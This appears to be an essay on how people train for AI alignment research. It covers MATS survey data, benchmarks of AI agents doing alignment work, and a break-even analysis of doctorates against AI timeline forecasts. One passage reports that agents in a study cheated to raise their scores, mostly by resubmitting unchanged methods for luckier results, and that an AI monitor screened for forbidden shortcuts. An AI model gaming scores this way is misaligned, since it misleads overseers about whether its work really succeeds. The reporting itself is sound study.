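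In 2025 MATS surveyed 123 alumni about what had helped them. Here too the published summary doesn't match its table. According to the summary, alumni mostly named connections and a stronger résumé, and named skills less often. In the table, better research or technical skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The summary is right if the three answers about reputation and contacts are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. Alumni seem to value both the training and the access to employers, but a survey can't show which got them their jobs. The employment figures are less usable. They put 94 per cent of one group at an AI safety organization and 100 per cent at a leading AI company, which looks like a coding error.

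None of these surveys and counts includes a comparison group. MATS could create one from its own records. In summer 2026, it put 63 people on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them, and these are the applicants most like the 126 who received offers. If MATS followed both groups for two years, it could detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in the share working on alignment, but probably not a difference of five points. Some people on the list will have joined MATS later or found another fellowship, so the study would measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, much as the NIH study did.

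### From a first paper to independent work

A paper that a fellow writes on a mentor's question is not an independent contribution, and a large team makes the fellow's part even harder to judge. Two papers that MATS features on its website, one on why AI models flatter their users and one on extracting hidden reasoning from commercial models, have 19 and 8 authors respectively. These are only two examples, but an outsider would struggle to tell from either what the fellow could do alone.

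Mentors seem to draw the same distinction, treating a good paper as a much lower bar than a research job. They judged that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed in winter 2023–24 could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 41 per cent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16 per cent could found a new research organization. The last figure understates how many could lead a project, because founding an organization takes more than research judgement.

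The fellows' ratings of their own progress are consistent with this. On ten-point scales, they thought their breadth of knowledge had improved by 1.93 points, their technical depth by 1.53 and their research taste by 1.35. It would make sense for taste to improve least in three months, since fellows have time to make only one or two large choices, though the differences are small and people are poor judges of their own taste.

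In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kidd explained that MATS aims to speed up people who are already on their way to becoming researchers, because producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of the few available mentors. MATS does not claim to turn beginners into researchers in 12 weeks. This answers the objection that fellows arrive with years of study, but it also means that the programme can't show that alignment needs little training.

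MATS's reply on selection is similar. Mentors' time is limited, and MATS expects a few exceptional people to account for most of its impact, so it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. That is a sensible way to run a fellowship, but it means the results apply only to the sort of people MATS admits. A field that wanted to train ten times as many people could not assume that the rest would do as well.

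The extension is MATS's best answer to the concern about independence. Mentors are less involved during those months and expect fellows to do more by themselves, though the research manager provides some of the missing support. A good extension project is therefore better evidence of independence than a good paper from the first 12 weeks, although fellows often keep working on the question they started with.

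Kidd described organizations that have money and urgent vacancies but still can't find enough candidates who meet their standard. Their teams are growing quickly, so they want people who will soon be able to manage others. He believed one manager on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 direct reports. A manager with that many reports has little time to choose problems for each of them, so a new researcher who still needs a mentor to choose their research question is hard to place, however good their first paper was.

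## AI systems that do alignment research

AI agents can now do much of what a fellow does once a mentor has provided the research question. On alignment problems with a clear numerical score, they have outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It is much less certain that they can choose which problems are worth working on. There is also little evidence on how beginners learn research when agents do most of the daily work.

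### Ten failures with a clear score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could train unwanted behaviour out of small AI models. It covered ten well-studied failures, including deception, flattery of the user, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Each agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score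 from a separate program, and began again.

The score came from three to five standard tests of the failure. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training. A model that rises from a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is higher when improvement is spread evenly across the tests. Closing 0.4 of the gap on each of three tests gives 0.40, but closing 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 gives only 0.32, although the ordinary average is 0.4 in both cases. The researchers also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and hid one further test from the agents.

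For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method also improved the model on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial on a much stronger model, an agent spent about 60 hours working on a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This score covers only the same ten failures.

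For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent.

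The comparison was biased in the agents' favor, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw their ideas run, so they could not fix flaws in a first attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Because the scores were noisy, the best one would have been higher than a typical score even if all the methods had been equally good.

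A second comparison is more informative about training. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same kind of literature survey, so they knew much of what the researchers had published. Removing the survey from a run on flattery cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. That was a single run, but it suggests that written knowledge helped the agents more than an expert's advice on where to begin.

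Tasks with clear scores suit agents because an agent can be wrong 149 times at little cost. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels, agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels. The work took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

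Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but only because people had anticipated cheating and checked for it.

Many alignment questions have no such score, including whether a future model will be safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. People who can't reliably judge the work may not notice its mistakes.

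### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could judge research proposals. Hasan Baig and Chen, the first authors of two of the main studies of whether AI can replace junior researchers, both worked on their studies through Anthropic's fellowship.

An AI system wrote 135 proposals for safety projects, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from an AI model, 3 meant something a fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed them with a partner, and then revised their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.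 The model being tested has to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would be right 77 per cent of the time. The 19 models they tested averaged 52 per cent, and their scores varied about as much as if every model had been guessing. With only 92 pairs, the luckiest of 19 guessers would get about 60 per cent on average. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort.

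Newer models were not clearly better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56. Even the lowest score, 41 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, could have come from guessing.

The researchers' own judgements were also unreliable at first:

| Judgements compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All judgements, before discussion | 53% |
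| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

The first three rows compare proposals written for the same research question, and the 83 per cent figure comes from only 18 comparisons. The final benchmark mostly pairs proposals written for different questions. Baig and colleagues checked each judgement against researchers outside that discussion, so conformity between partners alone doesn't explain why discussion raised agreement.

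Low agreement is compatible with some skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If researchers make mistakes independently, agreement of 53 per cent implies that each is right about 62 per cent of the time, and agreement of 77 per cent implies 87 per cent. But researchers who follow the same fashion in the field will make the same mistakes, so they could agree often and still be wrong.

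The labels also come from only a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three supplied 79. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better. TASTE therefore shows that models are poor at predicting the considered opinions of a few safety researchers, but it is weaker evidence that models are poor at choosing good research.

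The discussions give a hint of what judgement consists of. Baig and colleagues attributed only 9 per cent of disagreements to someone not knowing relevant earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21 per cent from weighing a project's importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More reading would have settled few of these disagreements, so judgement in alignment seems to depend on more than knowledge of earlier work.

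### Experiments and everyday research tasks

Research judgement includes choosing a problem and designing experiments for it, and models are much better at designing the experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much compute each model needed to match the best expert attempt. A separate agent wrote all the code for the models so that programming skill would not affect their results.

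The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. These problems come from AI development in general, and progress on them is easier to score than progress on many alignment questions. But a beginner can no longer assume that humans are better than AI at planning the next experiment.

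OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to agents in their daily work and that would take a person two to four hours. The company reported in November that agents completed 46 per cent of these without help. Success depended heavily on the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

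AI agents still need more supervision on longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in the six months before September, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

These percentages describe the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that agents can do 46 per cent of research. Researchers probably keep the work they expect agents to get wrong, and may delegate harder tasks as agents improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

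Tests outside OpenAI also found limits. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

### A shorter climb or a missing first step

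Optimistically, AI could supply the knowledge that newcomers have not had time to learn. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) proposed a growth model in which AI can give each researcher access to more existing knowledge and predict which combinations of it are promising. An alignment researcher who knows little statistics could rely on an AI agent for the statistical work, much as Hoff and Mazor relied on Faggin to turn their design into a chip.

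In Jones's model, researchers can find suitable colleagues without difficulty, so an AI colleague would not shorten their training. But alignment is such a small field that some specialists are hard to find, and AI agents could help most on teams that would otherwise lack one.

Newcomers still have to know enough to check the agents' work. Someone with little training in statistics might accept the best of twenty identical runs as an improvement, a mistake that most of the cheating agents tried to exploit. An agent can help a beginner reach the frontier sooner only if the beginner or a colleague can detect the agent's errors.

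The same results can also be interpreted pessimistically. If agents can monitor experiments and fix code for a few dollars an hour, mentors have less reason to give that work to beginners. Employers would then want people with good judgement, as many of those MATS interviewed already expect, but there would be fewer junior jobs where people could develop it. Each organization would save money by hiring only experienced people, and the field would later run short of them.

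Which interpretation is right depends on how people acquire judgement. If they learn mainly by choosing an idea and seeing how it turns out, agents that run tests quickly should help. Chen and colleagues' agents tested a method every hour or two, on average. A fellow who used agents to test one idea each working day would see about 60 results in 12 weeks.

However, the fellow would mostly learn from those 60 results which methods raise a score, not whether the score measures anything important, which may take years to become clear. Chen and colleagues found that gains on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests, so somebody had to choose a varied set. They expect people to keep choosing or building the benchmarks while agents search for methods. Beginners would therefore need practice at designing tests, which fast experiments alone do not provide.

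Researchers may also learn from the tedious parts of the work. Someone who reads hundreds of a model's answers by hand may notice a behaviour that no benchmark measures, and someone who spends a week finding a bug learns how a result can mislead. If judgement comes largely from such experience, researchers who hand this work to agents will lose some of their training.

### Learning with an AI assistant

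A small randomized trial gives some support to the pessimistic view. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Soon afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

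The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they supervise agents. Some people who used the assistant still did well on the quiz, especially those who asked it to explain things. They may already have been more interested in learning, so the trial doesn't show that everyone would benefit from asking for explanations.

The trial covered one short session and tested knowledge of a particular library, which programmers may no longer need to memorize. It provides little evidence about whether months of working with agents would make someone worse at choosing research problems.

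AI can make some research faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to an older or a newer model and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. The group with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. METR measured the program's speed, not what the participants learned, so the gain in output could have come with better, worse or unchanged understanding.

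Alignment fellowships could test the effect on learning directly, since their fellows already work with agents. A programme could ask a randomly chosen half of its fellows to write down what they expect from each experiment, and why, before an agent runs it. At the end, all the fellows would predict, without AI help, the results of completed but unpublished experiments. The known results would be a better standard for scoring them than the opinions used in TASTE. With 120 fellows, the study could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, but it would miss a small benefit.

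## The doctorate as a route into alignment research

A fellow has time to make one or two large research choices in 12 weeks. A doctoral student keeps making them for several years, and some alignment researchers think it takes about five to become a research lead. Others think a university is a poor place to spend those years while companies are building powerful AI elsewhere. Whether a doctorate is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it improves someone's later research and how long that research will still make a difference, and nobody has measured either. On plausible guesses, a doctorate makes sense for someone who wants to lead, can write the thesis on alignment, and expects research to keep making a difference for close to a decade or more, but rarely for someone who wants to be a research contributor.

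### The case for a doctorate

The fullest argument in favour is *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan. It mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research non-profit. He thinks research leads stand out because they can generate new ideas and tell which ones are worth pursuing. He argues that learning to do this typically takes around five years and requires working on a variety of projects and finding out what fails.

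Students learn to judge research ideas faster with a mentor. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone might test only ten in five years. A student who brings one idea a week to an experienced adviser hears opinions on about 250 in the same time, along with the reasons. An opinion is less reliable than a result, and a student could absorb an adviser's prejudices. Gleave and his co-authors advise students to learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can, and take it as a good sign when a student starts to disagree with the adviser.

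Other jobs seldom give this kind of practice. Managers at AI companies often set the research agenda, and many alignment non-profits have fixed agendas and few senior staff to learn from. Independent researchers can work on anything but usually have no mentor, and Gleave and colleagues think most people need to meet with one for at least an hour every two weeks. A doctoral student has funding for three to five years, which is long enough to try two or more risky agendas.

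Supporters also say the doctorate teaches experimental discipline, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, repeating a run from different random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the result is. But a good mentor can teach these habits in much less than five years, so they are a better argument for close supervision than for a degree.

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai (2024) makes a more modest case, for applying rather than enrolling. Applications take a few days to a few weeks, and each costs about $80. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following autumn, so an applicant has most of a year to find something better. Chughtai wrote for people who leave a programme such as MATS without a job. A doctorate offers them roughly the freedom of a short research grant with much steadier funding, and it is one of the easier ways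 for foreigners to get long-term permission to work in the United States.

The best doctoral programmes are hard to get into and look for evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers. A fellowship can provide both, so for many people it will be a step towards a doctorate.

### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany. Their main complaint is that most academic papers change nothing. A student may spend a year on a problem that turns out not to matter in practice, or solve a real one without the right people noticing. Researchers inside an AI company hear about safety problems as they arise and can apply their own solutions.

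Computing power is another limit. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then they have to persuade someone with a larger budget to test it at full scale. They also can't examine the internal workings of the most advanced commercial models. The former student regularly dropped ideas for experiments because they needed too much computing power. Limited computing power matters less in interpretability, theory and the design of tests, where small models or modest budgets are often enough.

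Feedback is also slow. A project lasts months or years, and the student learns only afterwards whether a journal or conference will accept it and whether anyone will use it. The supervisor may offer one meeting a week and know little about the topic. Many students become unhappy in these conditions, and Gleave and colleagues accept that PhD students' mental health is notoriously bad.

Gleave's side says doctoral students get feedback quickly and the former student says they get it slowly, but they mean different kinds of feedback. An adviser can say within a week whether an idea looks promising, but a student may wait years to learn whether the result was useful. The two sides also compare the doctorate with different alternatives. It gives more feedback than working alone, but probably less than working in a good company team. Both sides think the mentor matters enormously, so a student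 with a weak adviser gets little of what Gleave promises.

A bad adviser can harm students. Some laboratories reward publication above everything else, teach students to write obscurely, or tolerate results that nobody can reproduce. Defenders of the doctorate agree that applicants should avoid such places, and suggest asking an adviser's current students hard questions before accepting an offer.

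Gleave and colleagues think that even a good doctorate does very little to help students judge whether a project's result would matter for safety, although it teaches them to predict whether the project will work. They recommend that students develop this judgment through safety conferences, internships, or working alongside safety researchers. *How to do a PhD in AI Safety* also warns students against crowded topics and against letting academic incentives steer their work.

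The former student does make one argument for a doctorate unrelated to training. An alignment organization that loses one applicant will usually hire another who cares about alignment. If the replacement would have done 90 per cent as well, the first applicant adds only the remaining tenth by taking the job. But a student who takes a university place from someone with no interest in safety adds a whole safety researcher to the field. The argument is weaker where organizations can't fill their vacancies, and several told MATS they could not.

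### Whether doctorates cause good research

Leading alignment researchers very often have doctorates, but the same pattern would appear even if doctorates taught nothing. If 1,000 talented people each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a research lead, with or without a doctorate, about 50 would become leads. If 800 of the 1,000 took doctorates because talented people usually do, about 40 of those leads would have one.

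Two other things could produce the pattern. Some employers have preferred people with doctorates for senior posts, so the degree may have helped them become leads without making them better at the job. Many of today's leads also chose their training before short apprenticeships in alignment existed, so the leads of 2035 may have a different mix of backgrounds.

If a doctorate does improve people, it probably does so by improving their research judgement, which requires an adviser with good judgement and time to share it. One doctoral student in the field guessed that a doctorate had a 70 per cent chance of improving judgement under such an adviser, but only a 20 per cent chance in general. If both guesses are right, at most two in seven students have such an adviser.

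A randomized trial could separate the effect of doctoral training from the talent of the people who choose it. Researchers would find people who can't decide whether to accept a doctoral offer and ask them to let a coin toss decide. With 200 volunteers, the trial could detect a rise from 20 to about 38 per cent in the share who become research leads, but it would probably miss a much smaller one. It would also take most of a decade, and some forecasters think the answer will no longer matter by then.

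### What employers ask for

Employers don't treat a doctorate as essential, at least for contributors. In its job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, as it stood in January 2026, Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, and told applicants they didn't need formal credentials. It did want significant engineering experience, some work on empirical AI research and some familiarity with AI safety. Its requirements for the London post, listed as *Research Engineer / Scientist*, were much the same.

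Some other roles have higher requirements. For a job training models to be honest and harmless, Anthropic asked for a master's degree or doctorate in computer science or a related field, or equivalent experience. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* (2026) is open to people who have or are finishing a doctorate in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or who have equivalent research experience. Anthropic is paying these fellows for expertise that took years to build, which they use to test and improve the company's models on questions that have no checkable answer.

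Outside alignment, the non-profit institute Ai2 advertises for a *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo* to build open AI models. It wants extensive experience of deep learning, "whether through a PhD in ML or equivalent hands-on industry work". All of these employers accept experience in place of a doctorate. But equivalent experience may take just as long to get, so the wording doesn't show that they would accept someone with only a few months of training.

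Anthropic's residency for established technical leaders is the closest of these to a lead's role. When Anthropic invited applications in November 2026, it argued that setting a direction and telling which work is worthwhile is increasingly the most important ability in AI research as AI models improve. This resembles Gleave's description of a lead. But Anthropic expects to find this ability in professors, company founders and senior engineers, and doesn't ask for a background in machine learning. It seems to think research judgement carries over from other fields. The residents will still work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so the company isn't relying on them to choose alignment problems from the first day.

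The minimum requirement for a job is also a poor guide to who gets it. Gleave and colleagues observe that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives two prominent exceptions, the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. Universities nearly always require a doctorate for a professorship. Chughtai thinks government agencies rely on degrees more than small start-ups do because the agencies find it harder to judge technical skill directly.

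### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows how much better a doctorate would have to make someone's research to repay the time. All the numbers are invented. One person trains for half a year and then produces one unit of alignment research a year. Another spends five years on a doctorate, producing 0.4 units a year during it and m units a year afterwards. If the time horizon is H years, and H is more than five, the two produce equal amounts when

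H − 0.5 = 2 + m(H − 5)

which gives

m = 1 + 2.5 / (H − 5)

After five years the first person has produced 4.5 units and the student 2. The student then has H − 5 years to make up the 2.5-unit difference. If the horizon is five years or less, no value of m is high enough. With a seven-year horizon, the student has to become 2.25 times as productive as the other person, with ten years 1.5 times, and with twenty about 1.17 times.

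The answer depends a good deal on the kind of doctorate. In the table below, a student whose thesis is in another field produces no alignment research until graduation, while one whose thesis is entirely on alignment produces 0.8 units a year. In the last column, the output of the person with short training no longer stays constant but rises to 1.5 units a year after the fifth year.

| Time horizon | Basic case | Thesis in another field | Thesis entirely on alignment | Four-year doctorate | Other person improves |
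|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | none | none | none | 2.90 | none |
| 7 years | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.75 |
| 10 years | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| 20 years | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

The subject of the thesis matters most at seven years. A student who works on alignment throughout barely falls behind, and needs a productivity gain of only a quarter to catch up. This is the main reason not to count a doctorate as five years of delay. Students publish as they go, and much alignment research can be done in a university. A student with a thesis in another field falls much further behind, and may also face the usual penalty for changing fields.

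The last column is a warning to both sides, because people learn at work too. The right comparison for someone with a doctorate is the same person after five years in a job. If a good job teaches as much as a doctorate does, m will be too low at any horizon.

One reader of Gleave's essay suggested that a doctorate might triple the quality of a person's research, which would make it worthwhile even if it halved the time left to do it. In the basic case, with m = 3, a doctorate is worthwhile once the horizon exceeds 6.25 years, or 7.25 if the thesis is in another field. So if the suggestion is right, a doctorate is probably worthwhile for anyone who expects to have eight years.

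Tripling output would be a large improvement, though. NIH's research programme for physicians, which had superb mentors, was associated with 64 per cent more publications, and that figure probably overstates the programme's effect. If a doctorate improved output by as much, it would take nearly nine years to make up for the time spent on it.

The reader reasoned that a few projects account for most of the value of research, so better judgement could have a very large effect. That is possible, but then the average may not reflect what happens to most people. If one student in ten became 21 times as productive and the other nine gained nothing, the average would still triple. Someone trying to do as much good as possible might accept those odds, but nine in ten students would have been better off with the shorter training.

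### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about how long human research will matter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one of the shortest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slow AI development. By their definition, a company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

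Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The conclusion depends heavily on one company's speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

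Those model runs typically imply that AI had the research taste of a median AI researcher by September 2026. If that were also true in alignment, the judgement that a doctorate teaches would lose much of its value before a new student could graduate. But the model estimates taste from the pace of progress, and AI systems judged safety proposals poorly in a direct test.

In the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that his views had changed a great deal over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded most by how quickly AI had learned to solve hard problems in mathematics. He accepts that AI shows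 little sign of asking deep new questions, but thinks this hardly matters for AI development, because companies mainly care whether a new method works.

This argument is less convincing for alignment. It is fairly easy to test whether a training method makes a model more capable, but harder to test whether a model would behave safely in a situation nobody has tried. AI could therefore automate the work of making models stronger well before it could be trusted to decide which safety problems matter. Human research judgement would keep some value during that time, though people might have only months to use it.

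Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion of AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep speeding up AI research without more computing power or new data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely.

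Other informed people give only broad estimates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) thought that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

Forecasts also change much faster than a student can finish a degree. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that, a few months later, Kokotajlo moved his date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who began a doctorate in September 2025 would have seen the project move its forecasts later once and earlier twice within 14 months.

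These dates only approximate the time horizon. Human alignment research might stop mattering before full automation if agents do most of it well enough, or it might matter afterwards if people still have to decide what counts as safe. A deliberate slowdown would also lengthen the horizon. Still, the dates show how much a new applicant's decision depends on which forecast is right. Someone who applies in December 2026 will start in the autumn of 2027, perhaps after the superhuman researcher arrives, and finish in about 2032, eight years before Erdil's median.

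### Planning for several horizons

Nobody knows the horizon, so planning for a single number makes little sense. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, used public Metaculus forecasts and found that a delay would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact. He warned that such forecasts are unreliable, and that allowing for this spreads the probability over more years.

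People who hear that powerful AI will probably come within ten years often make the mistake of planning as if it will come in exactly ten, when it could come in one. The calculation suggests that this uncertainty can favour the doctorate, although the chance of an early arrival is sometimes given as a reason to start research at once. A student can fall at most 2.5 units behind if the horizon is short, but there is no fixed limit to how far ahead a researcher improved by the doctorate can get if it is long.

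| Chance of each horizon | Average horizon | m needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years for certain | 10 years | 1.50 |
| 50% 3 years, 50% 17 years | 10 years | 1.32 |
| 20% 2 years, 30% 10 years, 50% 20 years | 13.4 years | 1.24 |
| 60% 2 years, 30% 5 years, 10% 20 years | 4.7 years | 1.95 |

The third row loosely follows Erdil's forecast and the fourth the AI Futures Project's, but the exact percentages are invented. In the fourth row the average horizon is shorter than the doctorate, but the doctorate is still worthwhile if it nearly doubles a person's output. This depends on the 10 per cent chance of having twenty years. If that chance falls to 5 per cent and the chance of a two-year horizon rises by 5 percentage points, m has to be almost 2.8.

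There is good reason to distrust the low figures. The calculation assumes a unit of research has the same value whenever it is done, but alignment research may matter most if powerful AI comes soon, because few people will have had time to work on the problem. If each unit is worth three times as much when the horizon is two years, the m needed in the fourth row rises to about 2.5. Lawsen adds that a short horizon probably means today's leading methods will scale up to very powerful AI, and those methods are harder to study in a university.

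Being free to leave early helps the student. Suppose the horizon is five years, and the student quits after two and starts producing one unit a year. The student's total is 3.8 units, only 0.7 less than that of someone who never enrolled. If students could always tell after two years whether the horizon was five years or twenty, the m needed in the fourth row would fall from 1.95 to about 1.6.

Real students won't know so clearly, and many find it hard to quit even when they should. Before starting the doctorate, the former student in Germany had decided to reconsider it later, and thought this made leaving easier. Chughtai cautions that leaving may upset an adviser and make life harder for the next applicant who cares about safety.

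### Leads, contributors and theorists

The result depends on the job because a doctorate improves some skills much more than others. Gleave himself thinks contributors learn what they need faster in a good engineering team. If a doctorate made a contributor 20 per cent more productive, it would take 17.5 years to make up for the time spent on it. That is a long time even on Erdil's forecast, and agents are already taking over the kind of work contributors do. Lawsen thinks it is a mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether one can go straight into a job, which seems especially true for contributors.

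A doctorate may help would-be leads mainly by improving their chance of becoming leads. Suppose a lead is worth five times as much to the field as a contributor, and a doctorate raises someone's chance of becoming a lead from 10 to 30 per cent. The average value of a year's work rises from 1.4 to 2.2 times a contributor's, so m is about 1.57 and the doctorate takes a little over nine years to break even. If a good job would have raised the chance to 20 per cent, the doctorate takes about 14 years to break even. A would-be lead should therefore compare particular offers. Gleave and colleagues think that an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

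In Gleave's plan, students spend the first year or two carrying out other people's ideas before pursuing their own. Someone who has already done that as an engineer can begin a doctorate with more independence and perhaps skip that stage.

Theorists lose the least by doing a doctorate, because many of them would have to study for years anyway. If someone would need three years to learn the necessary mathematics independently, that person and a doctoral student will have produced the same amount after five years, so any improvement from the doctorate is a gain. Theorists also need little computing power, and they depend more on mentors because they have few experiments to test their ideas against. But a mathematician who already has the background doesn't need those three years of study, so the basic case applies.

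AI may also be changing the value of a theorist's training. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so skill at proofs is becoming less scarce. A doctorate spent mostly on proving theorems that an adviser has chosen would be poor preparation for alignment theory, where the harder part is often working out what one would have to prove about a system to show that it is safe.
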